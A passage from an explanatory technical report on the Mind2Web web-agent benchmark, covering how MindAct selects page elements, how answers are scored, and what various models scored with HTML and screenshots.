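An alternative is to have the model write out the element. In the minivan example, it would write the code of the date button, and a program would look for the matching element on the page. Deng and colleagues tried both methods with Flan-T5-base. Choosing gave an element accuracy of 43.6% on the cross-task split, compared with 20.2% for writing. The figures were 32.1% and 13.9% on the cross-website split, and 33.9% and 14.2% on the cross-domain split. Writing was also less accurate than taking the ranker's top choice, even though Flan-T5-base has more than twice as many parameters as the ranker.

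Deng and colleagues had expected choosing an element to work better than writing one. Earlier research on grounding, including work by three of them, suggested that models need fewer examples to learn to discriminate between options than to generate an answer, and that what they learn generalizes better to new cases. Picking a letter probably also helps by preventing two errors. A model that writes out an element can reproduce its code too inaccurately for a program to find it, or write an element that doesn't exist.

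The comparison changes more than the form of the answer, though. With multiple choice, the model goes through the shortlist in ten or more small groups, while a model that writes its answer gets one attempt. Some of the gain may come from the repeated questions.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with a much larger model. Its system, SeeAct, works in two stages. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words. It then has to match this description to an element on the page. In one variant, it writes the element's type and exact text, and a program searches the page for them. In another, it chooses from lettered options, as in MindAct, but in groups of 17, so 50 candidates fit into three questions.

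On 30 tasks from each split, GPT-4V's step success rate when choosing from lettered options was 39.1% for cross-task, 32.7% for cross-website and 42.0% for cross-domain. When it wrote out the element's attributes instead, the rates were 16.1%, 12.1% and 19.0%. Many elements have no text to write out, or have their label in a neighbouring element. When people matched the model's descriptions to elements by hand, the rates were between 61.9% and 65.0%, so GPT-4V often described the right action but failed to choose the right option.

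Later models have weakened the case against having a model write its answer instead of choosing from options. *ScribeAgent*, which generates the target directly, reached step success rates two to three times those of the fine-tuned Flan-T5 that writes its answers. On the cross-task split, that would put it in about the same range as MindAct's fine-tuned models. ScribeAgent also had far more specialised training data, so its results show that writing can work, but not that it works better than choosing.

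Many agents now use a compromise in which the model identifies an element only by its id. In the Mind2Web prompt of *TRAD* (2024), a paper on agents that learn from retrieved examples, the model answers with a command such as CLICK and an id. The agent in *Region4Web* (2026) writes commands like `click('a324')`. *MAG* (2026), a web-agent benchmark, supplies a numbered list of elements and forbids any id not on the list. The model still chooses from existing elements, but it sees all the listed ones together and answers once. On the rental page, this would let it compare the pick-up and return date buttons from the start.

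MindAct's tournament may put newer models at a disadvantage. The programmer who wrote Inspect Evals' version of the test by Deng and colleagues suspects that its unusual format favours models trained on it and understates what general-purpose models can do. This is a personal opinion, and no experiment compares the tournament with a single question answered by id while keeping the steps, model and shortlist the same. But the results for Flan-T5-XL with and without fine-tuning are consistent with the suspicion.

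### The None option

The "None" option reduces the number of questions the model must answer. Without it, an element from every group would advance to the next round, and every step would take 13 questions. The option also lets the model indicate that the right element is missing, which is the case in most groups.

GPT-3.5's element accuracy was only about 20% on all three splits, and Deng and colleagues name its tendency to choose None too often as one possible cause. The model would answer that the task could not be finished on the current page, which they call "somewhat accurate", since most tasks need several pages. On the rental page, for instance, no single action leads from the date button to a booked minivan. But the model only has to choose the next action, and a single None for the group containing the date button fails the step.

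The prompt's wording may contribute to the problem. It allows None if the correct action is not "in the page above", but the model can choose only from the listed elements. If a suitable element appears in the snippet but not among the choices, the right answer is unclear. The question also comes directly after an instruction to complete the whole task.

Zheng and colleagues use None differently in SeeAct. GPT-4V describes the element it wants before it sees the choices, then selects None if no option matches. It therefore compares the options with its description rather than judging them against the task. This seems a clear improvement, but SeeAct also differs from MindAct in its model, its use of screenshots and its group size, so we can't tell from its results how much the new wording contributed.

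Models also make the opposite mistake, giving an answer when the target isn't among the choices. In another variant of SeeAct, GPT-4V had to read off a number printed next to the target in the screenshot, or answer "NA" if the target had no number. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the model had described the right action but given the wrong number. In 54 of them, the target had no number and the model made one up. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often GPT-4V answered "NA" correctly.

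When the shortlist omits the target, as with the date button in 51st place, the step scores zero whether the model chooses None or clicks an irrelevant element. The way to maximize the score is therefore to guess whenever the model would otherwise end without an answer. This would be a bad strategy on a live website, where a wrong click on a booking page can cost money. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from earlier attempts, reuses the original ranker with ten candidates plus None, and attributes failures on steps with a missing target to the shortlist rather than the model's reasoning.

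### Whether the order of the elements matters

MindAct shuffles the candidates before it forms the groups, so the date button may appear with the return date in one run and with footer links in another. Deng and colleagues ran each Flan-T5 model five times with different random groupings. Flan-T5-base averaged a step success rate of 41.5% on the cross-task split, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The standard deviation was below one point for all three models on all three splits.

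Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue (2024), in *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance*, found a much larger effect on VisualWebArena, a set of working websites that researchers run on their own computers. The agent receives a screenshot with numbered elements and a text list of the page's elements, normally in DOM tree order. When Chi and colleagues shuffled this list, the share of tasks that GPT-4V completed fell from 74% to 44%. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell from 64% to 37%, about as low as when they kept the list in order but deleted all the HTML text.

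Two other orders were also tested, both using only the elements' positions on the screen. The raster order runs from left to right and top to bottom, like English text. The other uses a method called t-SNE to keep elements that are close on the screen close in the list.

| Order of the list | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM tree | 74.1% | 64.0% | 27.8% |
| t-SNE | 61.1% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
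| Raster | 53.7% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Random | 37.0% | 37.0% | 20.4% |

GPT-4V scores 37% with random order in this comparison but 44% in the experiment on removing information, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference is four tasks out of only about fifty.

The choice of tasks, like the small sample, is a reason for caution. To save money, Chi and colleagues used easy tasks that the original agent had already solved with the list in DOM order. This selection favours DOM order, so the drop is probably smaller on tasks chosen without regard to earlier success. Their results on OmniACT, a test with screenshots of desktop programs and websites, support this. They did not select tasks this way there, and with elements that a detection program had found in the screenshot, GPT-4V scored about 5 points lower in random order than in t-SNE order, and Gemini about 8 points lower.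 However, OmniACT has no DOM order to compare with, so the full drop from shuffling might be larger.

The two studies shuffled different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict even allowing for this. MindAct changes which candidates share a question, but the snippet above the choices keeps the order and nesting of the page. In the minivan prompt, the date button is still inside the rental form whichever letter it has. On VisualWebArena, the list is the agent's only text version of the page, so shuffling it can separate a field from its label. Chi and colleagues noticed that agents often used neighbouring entries as clues and had trouble when related elements were far apart. The explanation also fits two other results: GPT-4V and Gemini did better with t-SNE, and Kil and colleagues found that adding the text of neighbours on the screen helped.

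Unlike GPT-4V, the Flan-T5 models had also been trained on shuffled groups, so relying on a particular grouping would not have helped them during training.

The scores also count different things. Mind2Web's step success rate covers single decisions, whereas VisualWebArena scores whole tasks, where failures on individual steps compound. If a task takes four actions and each must succeed, a fall from 93% to 82% per action lowers task success from 75% to 45%. This is only a rough guide, because agents on working websites can sometimes recover from a mistake.

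A model's average score can stay steady even if its answers to individual steps change when the choices are regrouped. If regrouping made each of the 2,094 cross-task steps an independent draw with a 41.5% chance of success, the average would still vary by only about one point from run to run. The results of Deng and colleagues therefore show that random grouping hardly affects the ranking of models. They don't show that a model would choose the same button each time, which matters to anyone using a single answer to decide where to click.

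### A preference for the first option

Shuffling the candidates doesn't move None, which is always option A in both the original prompt and Inspect Evals' version. A model that tends to pick the first option, or the letter A, would therefore look the same as one that is too cautious. This tendency could explain some of GPT-3.5's None answers. The five random groupings can't rule it out, both because they never moved None and because they involved only Flan-T5. Giving None a different letter in each question would be a simple check.

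Zheng and colleagues did give letter A to a candidate, but they saw a related problem in how GPT-4V chose among candidates. When several looked alike, it tended to pick the first one that seemed to fit. They show a page with several "Schedule" buttons whose HTML is identical, so the model has only their order to go by.

Recent work suggests that an option's position affects a model's choice more than the letter that labels it. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the model Qwen chose from small sets of images for 300 prompts. It still favoured the first image when the researchers replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order. It picked that image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if it had no position preference, and its choice changed with the order on 62.7% of the prompts. Choosing an image is partly a matter of taste, though, so this bias should be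 weaker when a question has one clearly correct button.

Web agents show a similar preference when several items on a page would suit the task. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) reports that they are more likely to click items near the start of the page, as people are. The paper concerns an item's position on the page, not its position among the options in a prompt, but the two often coincide when the options are listed in page order.

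Models do not always favour the first position. In *Ranked by Position* (2026), a language model ranked films for a recommendation system. The researchers moved one film through every position in the input and left the rest of the list unchanged. Irrelevant films ranked best when placed somewhat before the middle, and worse at the very beginning and at the end. The average rank varied by 3.09 places, compared with 0.06 for a model designed to ignore order. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose songs from randomly ordered lists. Position bias was low for most of the models and stronger in people.

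The size and direction of the bias evidently depend on the model and the task, so a correction for GPT-3.5 might not suit a model from 2026. One remedy that doesn't require knowing the direction is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and trust only unanimous answers. In a version of the image test where Qwen named only its choice, it gave the same answer in every order on 46% of the prompts. On these, it beat random choice by 0.123 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.047 on all prompts. MindAct would need 30 to 39 calls per step to ask every question in three orders, and it would still need a rule for steps where the answers disagree.

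## How an answer is scored

MindAct ends each step with one element and one operation, or with no answer. A program then compares the result with the recording, using four measures that Deng and colleagues defined. Element accuracy scores the choice of element, and operation F1 scores the predicted operation. Step success rate requires both to be right, and task success rate requires this for every step of a task. Later papers have kept these definitions. They include *AgentBench* and *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), which is about agents that predict the effects of their actions.

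### Elements that count as correct

Clicking the number inside the pick-up date button has the same effect as clicking the button, but the recording names only one of the two elements. To avoid marking the other as wrong, Deng and colleagues use a simple rule to find equivalent elements:

1. Start at the recorded target. If it isn't clickable, go up through the elements that contain it until one is.
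2. Accept this clickable element.
3. Also accept every visible element inside it that lies within its rectangle on the rendered page.

Suppose the worker's click on the rental page landed on the number 19. The nearest clickable element is the pick-up date button around it, so the rule accepts the button and the two nested `span` elements that hold the number. Element accuracy for the step is 1 if the model chooses any of these and 0 otherwise.

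The rectangle presumably matters most for menus. In the HTML, a drop-down panel is often nested inside the menu item that opens it, but it appears below the item on the screen. Clicking a link in the panel does something different from clicking the item. The rule doesn't accept the link because it lies outside the item's rectangle.

The rule can still count a wrong answer as correct. On many shopping sites, each product has a clickable card with a small heart-shaped button in one corner for saving the product. If the target is the card, choosing the heart would count as correct because it lies inside the card's rectangle, even though clicking it doesn't open the product page. The rule can also reject a right answer, because it doesn't cover equivalent elements elsewhere on the page, such as a second link to the same place.

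Deng and colleagues checked by hand 100 cases in which the rule had moved up from the recorded target to a larger element. They report that the check confirmed the approach but don't say how many errors they found. Even with no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate in such cases would be about 3%. The check also covered only elements the rule accepted, so it can't show how many equivalent elements the rule missed.

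In a sample of 426 tasks summarised in the Hugging Face viewer, each step has between 0 and 14 acceptable elements. The OSU NLP Group's data mark which element the worker originally chose and which one the rule found at the top, so a stricter scorer could accept only the worker's choice.

### Comparing the operations

For the operation, the program compares two short strings word by word. *Beyond Self-Reflection* gives the formula, which treats each string as a set of words:

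```
precision      P = shared words / words in the model's operation
recall         R = shared words / words in the recorded operation
operation F1     = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

If the recorded operation is "TYPE Brooklyn" and the model answers "TYPE Brooklyn NY", two of the model's three words are in the recording, so precision is 2/3. Both recorded words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. F1 would be the same if the two strings were swapped. A CLICK has no value, so its F1 is either 1 or 0.

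The word TYPE also counts as a match, which inflates the score when the typed value is short. In the truck rental on Budget's website, the user typed the zip code 08817. A model that typed a different zip code would still get an F1 of 0.5, even though it would search the wrong place. Sets also ignore word order, so "April 5" and "5 April" match perfectly.

*Ponder & Press* (2024), a paper on an agent that works from screenshots, describes a different calculation that, for TYPE, compares only the values and leaves out the name of the operation. The Brooklyn example would then score 0.67 instead of 0.8. Small differences in operation F1 between papers may therefore come from the scoring program.

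A larger problem is that most steps are clicks. *Ponder & Press* first let GPT-4o choose the operations, then replaced every one with CLICK and left the chosen elements unchanged.

| Split | F1, GPT-4o's operations | F1, always CLICK | Step success, GPT-4o's operations | Step success, always CLICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 72.6% | 83.5% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| Cross-website | 72.3% | 80.8% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
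| Cross-domain | 71.6% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 35.5% |

Always choosing CLICK raised GPT-4o's operation F1 by 8 to 12 points but made it worse at the task, because it could no longer fill in any fields. The same happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CLICK shares no words with a TYPE or SELECT operation, so the F1 for always clicking is also an estimate of the share of steps that are clicks, roughly five in six. GPT-4o must often have chosen to type or select where the worker had clicked.

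An operation F1 of 80% is thus no evidence that a model types when it should. *Ponder & Press* recommends step success as the main measure for this reason. *AgentBench* also uses step success as its main measure, but because even the best models completed fewer than one task in ten, too few for task success to be informative.

### A rental task, step by step

Step success and task success have no partial credit:

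```
step success = 1 if the element is acceptable and operation F1 = 1
               0 otherwise
task success = 1 if every step of the task has step success 1
               0 otherwise
```

The table shows all four measures applied to a shortened version of the minivan rental. The first three recorded actions come from the prompt by Deng and colleagues. The last two and all the model's answers are invented.

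| Step | Recorded action | Model's answer | Element | F1 | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location field, TYPE Brooklyn | Location field, TYPE Brooklyn NY | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | "Brooklyn, NY, US", CLICK | "Brooklyn, NY, US", CLICK | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Pick-up date button, CLICK | Number 19 inside the button, CLICK | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | April 5 in the calendar, CLICK | April 8 in the calendar, CLICK | 0 | 1 | 0 |
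| 5 | Menu for renter's age, SELECT 22 | Menu for renter's age, TYPE 22 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | | 80% | 86% | 40% |

The model finds the right element in four out of five steps and gets most of the words right, but only two steps succeed, so task success is 0.

Step success counts the errors in steps 1 and 4 as equal failures. In step 1, the model picks the right field but adds two letters to the name of the city. On the real website this would probably bring up the same suggestion, but the step fails just as it would if the model had clicked an advertisement. In step 4, the model picks the right operation but the wrong element, and the customer would get the van three days late.

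A step succeeds only if the model chooses an acceptable element, so the step success rate is never higher than element accuracy. The difference between them is the share of steps on which the model chose an acceptable element but got the operation wrong. Deng and colleagues measured a difference of 3 points for their best fine-tuned model on the cross-task split and almost 11 points for GPT-4 on the cross-domain split. On the cross-domain split, GPT-4 got the operation wrong in more than a quarter of the steps where it chose an acceptable element.

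### The correct history at every step

Every question comes with the recorded page and history, so the failure in step 1 doesn't affect step 2. Similarly, the page after step 4 shows April 5 as the pick-up date even though the model chose April 8. The step success rate therefore measures how often a model gets a step right when all the earlier steps went as recorded.

This makes the offline test easier than a live session in one respect. In a live session, an agent that chose April 8 would face a page with the wrong date and would have to notice the error. But the offline test also gives the agent no chance to correct its mistake. A live agent could reopen the calendar and pick April 5, and the mistake would no longer matter, while in the offline test the wrong answer still counts in the score.

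The supplied history also gives the model some information about the worker's route. Suppose a model would set the dates before the city. It fails the step where the worker typed the city, but in the next question the city is already filled in, so the model can go on to the dates. It therefore fails only a step or two because of the difference in order, instead of the whole sequence. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) reports its scores both with and without credit for such interchangeable steps.

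Task success is a much stricter measure than step success. A model that gets six of seven steps right gets the same task score as one that gets none right. The six correct steps still raise its step success rate, which is one reason to read the two rates together.

A task counts as a success if the model's answer at every step matches the recording. The model answers each step separately, with the correct page and history supplied, so it never carries out a whole task itself. It also never has to decide when to stop, because none of the three operations declares a task finished and the questions end after the last recorded step.

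### How small error rates add up

The best step success rate that Deng and colleagues report is 52.0%, from Flan-T5-XL on the cross-task split. If each step succeeded with this probability, independently of the others, a task of average length would succeed with a probability of:

```
0.52^7.3 = 0.008, or about 0.8%
```

The average of 7.3 steps per task is for the whole dataset. The cross-task split has 2,094 steps in 252 tasks, or 8.3 per task, which would lower the predicted task success rate to 0.4%. The measured rate was 5.2%, or 13 tasks, compared with only one or two under the simple calculation.

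Much of the gap probably comes from differences in length. The Hugging Face sample has tasks with as few as 2 steps and as many as 29. At 52% per step, a two-step task succeeds 27% of the time, while a task with 12 steps almost never does. The short tasks raise the average far more than the long ones lower it. If a third of tasks had 3 steps, a third had 7 and a third had 12, the average length would still be about 7.3, but the predicted success rate would be:

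```
(0.52^3 + 0.52^7 + 0.52^12) / 3 = 5.0%
```

These lengths are made up, so the close match with 5.2% is a coincidence. But the example shows that variation in length alone could produce a gap of this size.

Steps are also unlikely to be independent. A model that chooses the right action on one page of a tidy website will tend to do so on the next, and Deng and colleagues found large differences in step success between websites. Suppose all tasks had seven steps, and a model succeeded on 70% of steps in half of the tasks and 34% in the other half. Its average would be 52%, as before. It would complete 8.2% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 4.1% overall, compared with 1.0% if all tasks were equally hard. Measuring how much each of the two effects contributes would require results for individual tasks.

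The same formula shows how reliable a model has to be at each step before it can complete most tasks.

| Step success | Task of 3 steps | Task of 7.3 steps | Task of 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 20% | 7% |
| 91% | 75% | 50% | 32% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 89% |

A model needs to get about 91% of steps right to complete half of the tasks of average length. That is slightly more than MindAct's shortlists allow on the cross-task split, where only 88.9% of steps have a correct element among the top 50. Like the prediction of 0.8%, these figures are probably too pessimistic for a real mixture of tasks, but they explain why a large improvement in step success can leave task success almost unchanged. Raising step success from 52% to 70% adds fewer than 7 points to the success rate on tasks of average length, while raising it from 80%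 to 91% adds 30.

Task length also affects comparisons between splits. If a model gets 52% of steps right, the formula gives a task success rate of 2.1% for cross-domain tasks, which average 5.9 steps, and 0.7% for cross-task ones, which average 7.6 steps. These averages come from the version with screenshots on Hugging Face. A model could therefore complete more tasks on unfamiliar websites without being any better at choosing actions there.

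Chance also has a large influence at such low rates. Flan-T5-large completed 18 cross-task tasks, while the bigger Flan-T5-XL completed 13 despite its higher step success rate. With 252 tasks and a success rate around 5%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, or between three and four tasks, so a difference of five tasks is weak evidence of which model is better. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 tasks per split, so its 2.0% task success rate on each split represents one completed task.

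### Averaging by task or by step

A step success rate for a whole split is an average, and there are two common ways to calculate it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls them macro and micro averaging:

```
by task (macro): work out the share of correct steps in each task,
                 then average these shares over all tasks
by step (micro): divide all correct steps by all steps
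```

Suppose a model gets both steps right in a two-step task and 2 of 8 steps right in a longer one. Its step success rate is (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5% when averaged by task, but 4/10 = 40% when averaged by step.

The two averages differ because they weight steps differently. When averaging by task, a step in the short task counts for half of that task's score, and a step in the long one counts for an eighth. In the Hugging Face sample, a step in the shortest tasks would count more than 14 times as much as one in the longest. Averaging by step gives every decision the same weight, but a 29-step task then counts as much as 14 or 15 two-step tasks, and one difficult website with long tasks can lower the whole average.

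Averaging by task measures how well a model does on a typical request, while averaging by step measures how often a single decision is right. The two averages are equal if the model is equally good on short and long tasks. If it does better on short ones, as in the example, the average by task is higher.

Deng and colleagues average element accuracy, operation F1 and step success by task. *Web Agents with World Models* does the same, and the survey describes this as the prevailing practice, established by Mind2Web. However, the documentation for Inspect Evals' version of Mind2Web defines step success rate as the proportion of steps with the right element and operation, which, read literally, is an average by step. GPT-4 scored 41.7% on the cross-task split in that version, compared with 36.2% in the original paper. The averaging could explain some of the difference, but the original GPT-4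 test also used only 50 tasks and ten candidates per step.

The 52.0% for Flan-T5-XL is an average by task, so it isn't exactly the probability that a randomly chosen step succeeds. If the model did better on short tasks, its success rate per step would be below 52%, and compounding that rate would predict a lower success rate for whole tasks.

### Steps without a correct element to choose

On some steps, the cleaning rules or the ranker remove every correct element before the model gets its choices. The OSU NLP Group warns that cleaning alone can leave a step's list of correct elements empty, even though the recorded target is still in the page's raw HTML.

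One way to score a step whose shortlist contains no correct element is to count it as a failure. *Beyond Self-Reflection*, which gives its model ten candidates, assigns zero to all of such a step's measures. This includes operation F1, so the model gets no credit even if it would have correctly answered CLICK. With ten candidates, about a quarter of cross-task steps have no correct element on the shortlist, so even a model that answered every other step perfectly would reach an operation F1 of only about 74%. An agent working from screenshots can score higher than that by always clicking.

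Counting these steps as failures makes sense when the score is meant to describe the whole system. If the ranker drops the date button, the user doesn't get a minivan, whichever part was at fault. When the score is used to compare the models that choose among the candidates, these failures lower every model's score by the same amount.

The alternative is to leave the steps out, as Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in the main results of *Why Generate a Click?*. Their agent chooses among numbered boxes on a screenshot, and they read its choice from the model's internal states instead of having it write out the action. They use no ranker. For each step, they crop the page to a part where the target is visible and offer up to 64 elements, which always include the target and its equivalents. The rest are chosen at random, which probably makes them easier to rule out than elements a ranker picks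 for their resemblance to the request.

Gan and colleagues exclude the 372 steps in which the target could not be shown at all. Comparing their step counts with those of the full splits on Hugging Face shows where the missing steps are.

| Split | All steps | Steps kept | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 1,339 | 1,253 | 86 (6.4%) |
| Cross-website | 1,019 | 973 | 46 (4.5%) |
| Cross-domain | 4,060 | 3,820 | 240 (5.9%) |

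The overall share of 5.8% is close to the 5.3% of targets that the cleaning rules removed from the original training data, so the list of correct elements may be empty for many of these steps. When Gan and colleagues compare their agent with other published results, they also give scores that count the 372 steps as failures.

Their larger model, when it writes its actions in the usual way, gets 50.4% of the remaining cross-task steps right. If this score is averaged by step, counting the 86 missing steps as failures would lower it to 50.4% × 1,253 / 1,339, or 47.2%. The difference grows with the number of missing targets. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 steps right. If 11 steps have no correct element on the shortlist, as with MindAct's 50 candidates, the model scores 50% with those steps included and 56% without them. With ten candidates and 26 such steps, leaving them out would raise the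 score to 68%.

Leaving out steps can also raise task success. If a seven-step task is missing the one step that a model couldn't get right, the task's success depends only on the other six. A scorer can prevent this by removing the whole task, but then the test loses more of its tasks from websites whose HTML is hard to clean.

Inspect Evals reduces the problem differently, by using the training tasks by default. Its documentation says the aim is to test the choice of action, not the ranker, which was trained on these tasks and should miss fewer targets on them. However, scores on these tasks are hard to compare with published results for the three test splits. Elsewhere, the documentation lists the cross-domain split as the default, so anyone running the test should set the split explicitly.

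## What models have scored, from HTML alone and with screenshots

In the first published results, from 2023, small models trained on Mind2Web chose actions better than GPT-4, which was given only three worked examples. Researchers have since added screenshots, larger training sets and notes from earlier attempts. Most also changed the shortlist, the prompt or the sample of tasks, so model quality alone doesn't explain the differences in their scores.

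### The first results

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Flan-T5 on the training tasks. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the demonstrations instead of fine-tuning them. The table shows step success rates.

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 41.0% | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| Flan-T5-large | 50.3% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
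| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks per split) | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

The last row understates GPT-4's relative performance because its 50 tasks were harder than average. On the same tasks, Flan-T5-XL scored 47.9%, 33.3% and 34.6%, which cuts Flan-T5-XL's lead to 12, 3 and 8 points. GPT-4 also had a shorter list of ten candidates, which could alone account for the 3-point gap on the cross-website split.

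Fifty tasks are also too few to measure small differences between models. Flan-T5-large beat Flan-T5-base by almost 6 points on the full cross-domain split, but Flan-T5-base scored half a point higher on the 50-task sample.

Flan-T5-XL's score falls by 13 points on new websites and 12 on new domains. Deng and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes almost entirely from the websites' design rather than their subject matter, because scores on the cross-domain split, where the subjects are also unfamiliar, are about the same as on the cross-website split. A language model has already learned from general text that renting a car involves a place and two dates, but it still has to identify how a particular site presents them. For example, the dates may be entered in a text field or through a button that opens a calendar.

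The ranker explains only a small part of the drop. It was also trained on the training websites, but its Recall@50 is only 3 to 4 points lower on the other two splits. One weakness of the argument about subject matter is that it assumes the websites in the two splits are equally difficult, and the cross-website split may have only ten of them. Later results with GPT-4V offer a way to check this.

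### Two reruns with other prompts

*AgentBench* reports results for 27 models, none of them trained on Mind2Web. The models had ten candidates to choose from and had to give a line of reasoning before each answer. GPT-4 had the highest step success rate at 29%. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, reached 26%, and Anthropic's Claude reached 25%. GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34B, an open model trained on program code, both reached 20%. The average was 11.6%.

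It is unclear which tasks these scores cover. The appendix names the cross-domain split, which has 912 tasks, but the overview lists 177 test tasks, the size of the original cross-website split. All but one of the 27 scores are whole percentages, as they would be if each model had answered exactly 100 questions. If so, the standard error for GPT-4 would be about 4.5 points, and its lead over the next two models could easily be due to chance.

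Claude 2 scored 0%, probably because the scoring program could not use its answers. Its predecessor scored 25%, and Claude 2 itself came close to the best model on WebShop, the simulated shop. A model that understood the pages at all should get some steps right by chance.

Deng and colleagues suggested that Flan-T5 did poorly without fine-tuning because it had seen little HTML and code. In these results, Code Llama beat the general-purpose Llama 2 by 12% to 7% among models with 7 billion parameters and by 14% to 13% among those with 13 billion. This is consistent with their suggestion, but the differences are small for a sample of this size.

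The second rerun is Inspect Evals' version of the test by Deng and colleagues. Its published results are for the cross-task split. The table also includes Flan-T5-XL's original scores for comparison.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | Flan-T5-XL (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element accuracy | 30.5% | 42.9% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Operation F1 | 49.2% | 31.3% | 65.0% | 75.7% |
| Step success | 19.6% | 17.4% | 41.7% | 52.0% |
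| Task success | 2.26% | 1.13% | 4.52% | 5.2% |

The task success rates correspond to 4, 2 and 8 tasks out of 177. The cross-task split in the version with screenshots also has 177 tasks, so the rerun seems to cover the whole split. That makes it a better sample than the 50 tasks originally used to test GPT-4.

GPT-4 scored 41.7% and Flan-T5-XL scored 52.0%, which led the programmer who wrote this version to suspect that the format favours models trained on it. GPT-4 chose an acceptable element slightly more often than Flan-T5-XL did, but it fell behind on the operation, which it got wrong on about a quarter of the steps where its element was acceptable. A model trained on a thousand recorded tasks learns that most actions are clicks and how workers recorded the rest, which a model given a few examples has to guess. The format therefore does seem to put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, though apparently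 not in choosing elements.

GPT-4o-mini is a more extreme case. It chose the right element much more often than GPT-3.5 but had a lower step success rate, because it got the operation wrong in 59% of the steps where it chose the right element. Its operation F1 was 31%, whereas answering CLICK every time would have scored roughly 83%. A model that can find the right button can presumably also choose to click it, so GPT-4o-mini probably often left out the line with the operation or worded it in a way the program did not recognise. Its step success rate of 17.4% is therefore a poor measure of how well it understands web pages.

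### Adding a screenshot

HTML is a verbose way to represent a page. Zheng and colleagues give an example of a page with 423 elements that takes 186,490 tokens as HTML but only 1,445 as an image for GPT-4V. To test models on both, they paired each saved page with its screenshot, producing the version of Mind2Web described earlier.

SeeAct, a web agent that uses GPT-4V, was tested with three ways of identifying an element: writing out its text, choosing from lettered text options, and giving its number on a screenshot with a numbered box around each candidate. The numbered boxes worked badly, although they are the most direct way to use the image. On 30 tasks per split, they gave step success rates of 20.3% on the cross-task split, 13.9% on cross-website and 23.7% on cross-domain. Choosing from text options gave rates about 18 points higher on the same tasks, so GPT-4V still needed the HTML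 to identify an element it had seen in the screenshot.

With text options, GPT-4V scored 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% on the complete splits. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored between 15% and 20%, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 around 8%.

The screenshot's contribution to GPT-4V's score is less certain. On the 30-task samples, GPT-4V beat the text-only GPT-4 by 7, 6 and 12 points. But GPT-4 chose from groups of five options in MindAct's tournament, while GPT-4V chose from groups of 17 and described the action before seeing the options. Any of these differences could have contributed to GPT-4V's lead.

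BLIP-2-T5-XL, which combines a T5 language model with an image encoder, allows a cleaner comparison. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same tasks as the text-only Flan-T5-XL. It scored 47.0%, 37.0% and 38.9%, compared with 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9% for Flan-T5-XL, so adding screenshots didn't improve any of the three scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the image encoder misses small details and was never adapted to web pages, and that some training screenshots may have rendered incorrectly. These explanations are specific to this model and its data, so the result doesn't rule out that screenshots help a model that can read them well.

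These scores also provide a check on the argument about subject matter. GPT-4V had no training on Mind2Web, so all three splits can be treated as equally new to it. Its scores show roughly how hard each split is, and a trained model's lead over GPT-4V shows how much training helped on that split.

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
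| GPT-4V, not trained on Mind2Web | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Difference | 13.3 points | 8.7 points | 2.1 points |

GPT-4V did worst on the cross-website split, which suggests that those few websites are simply harder. Measured against GPT-4V's scores, the advantage from training shrinks from 13 points on familiar websites to 9 on new websites in familiar domains and 2 in new domains. Unfamiliar subjects thus seem to matter, and the difficulty of the cross-website split hid their effect in the original results. BLIP-2-T5-XL shows the same pattern, with leads of 7, 5 and 2 points. The evidence is limited, since the cross-website split has only 142 tasks with screenshots and the comparison relies on a single untrained model.

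The evidence better supports Deng and colleagues' other point, that the difficulty is in finding the element. When people matched GPT-4V's descriptions to elements by hand, its step success rate was at least as high on the cross-website split as on the other two. It described suitable actions on those websites but had more trouble picking the elements from a list.

### Reading the choice from inside the model

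Most of what a web agent writes is a choice from a short list. An answer such as `click(6)` names one of a few operations and one of a few dozen boxes, but the model generates it one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. Gan and colleagues asked whether the choice can be read from the model before it writes anything.

They used two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba that accepts images and text. The prompt contains the goal, the action history, a screenshot with numbered boxes and a list of possible texts to enter, such as words from the goal and the options of the menus on the page. While processing the prompt, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of text and every patch of the image. Gan and colleagues trained three small networks, called decision heads, to make the choice from these hidden states:

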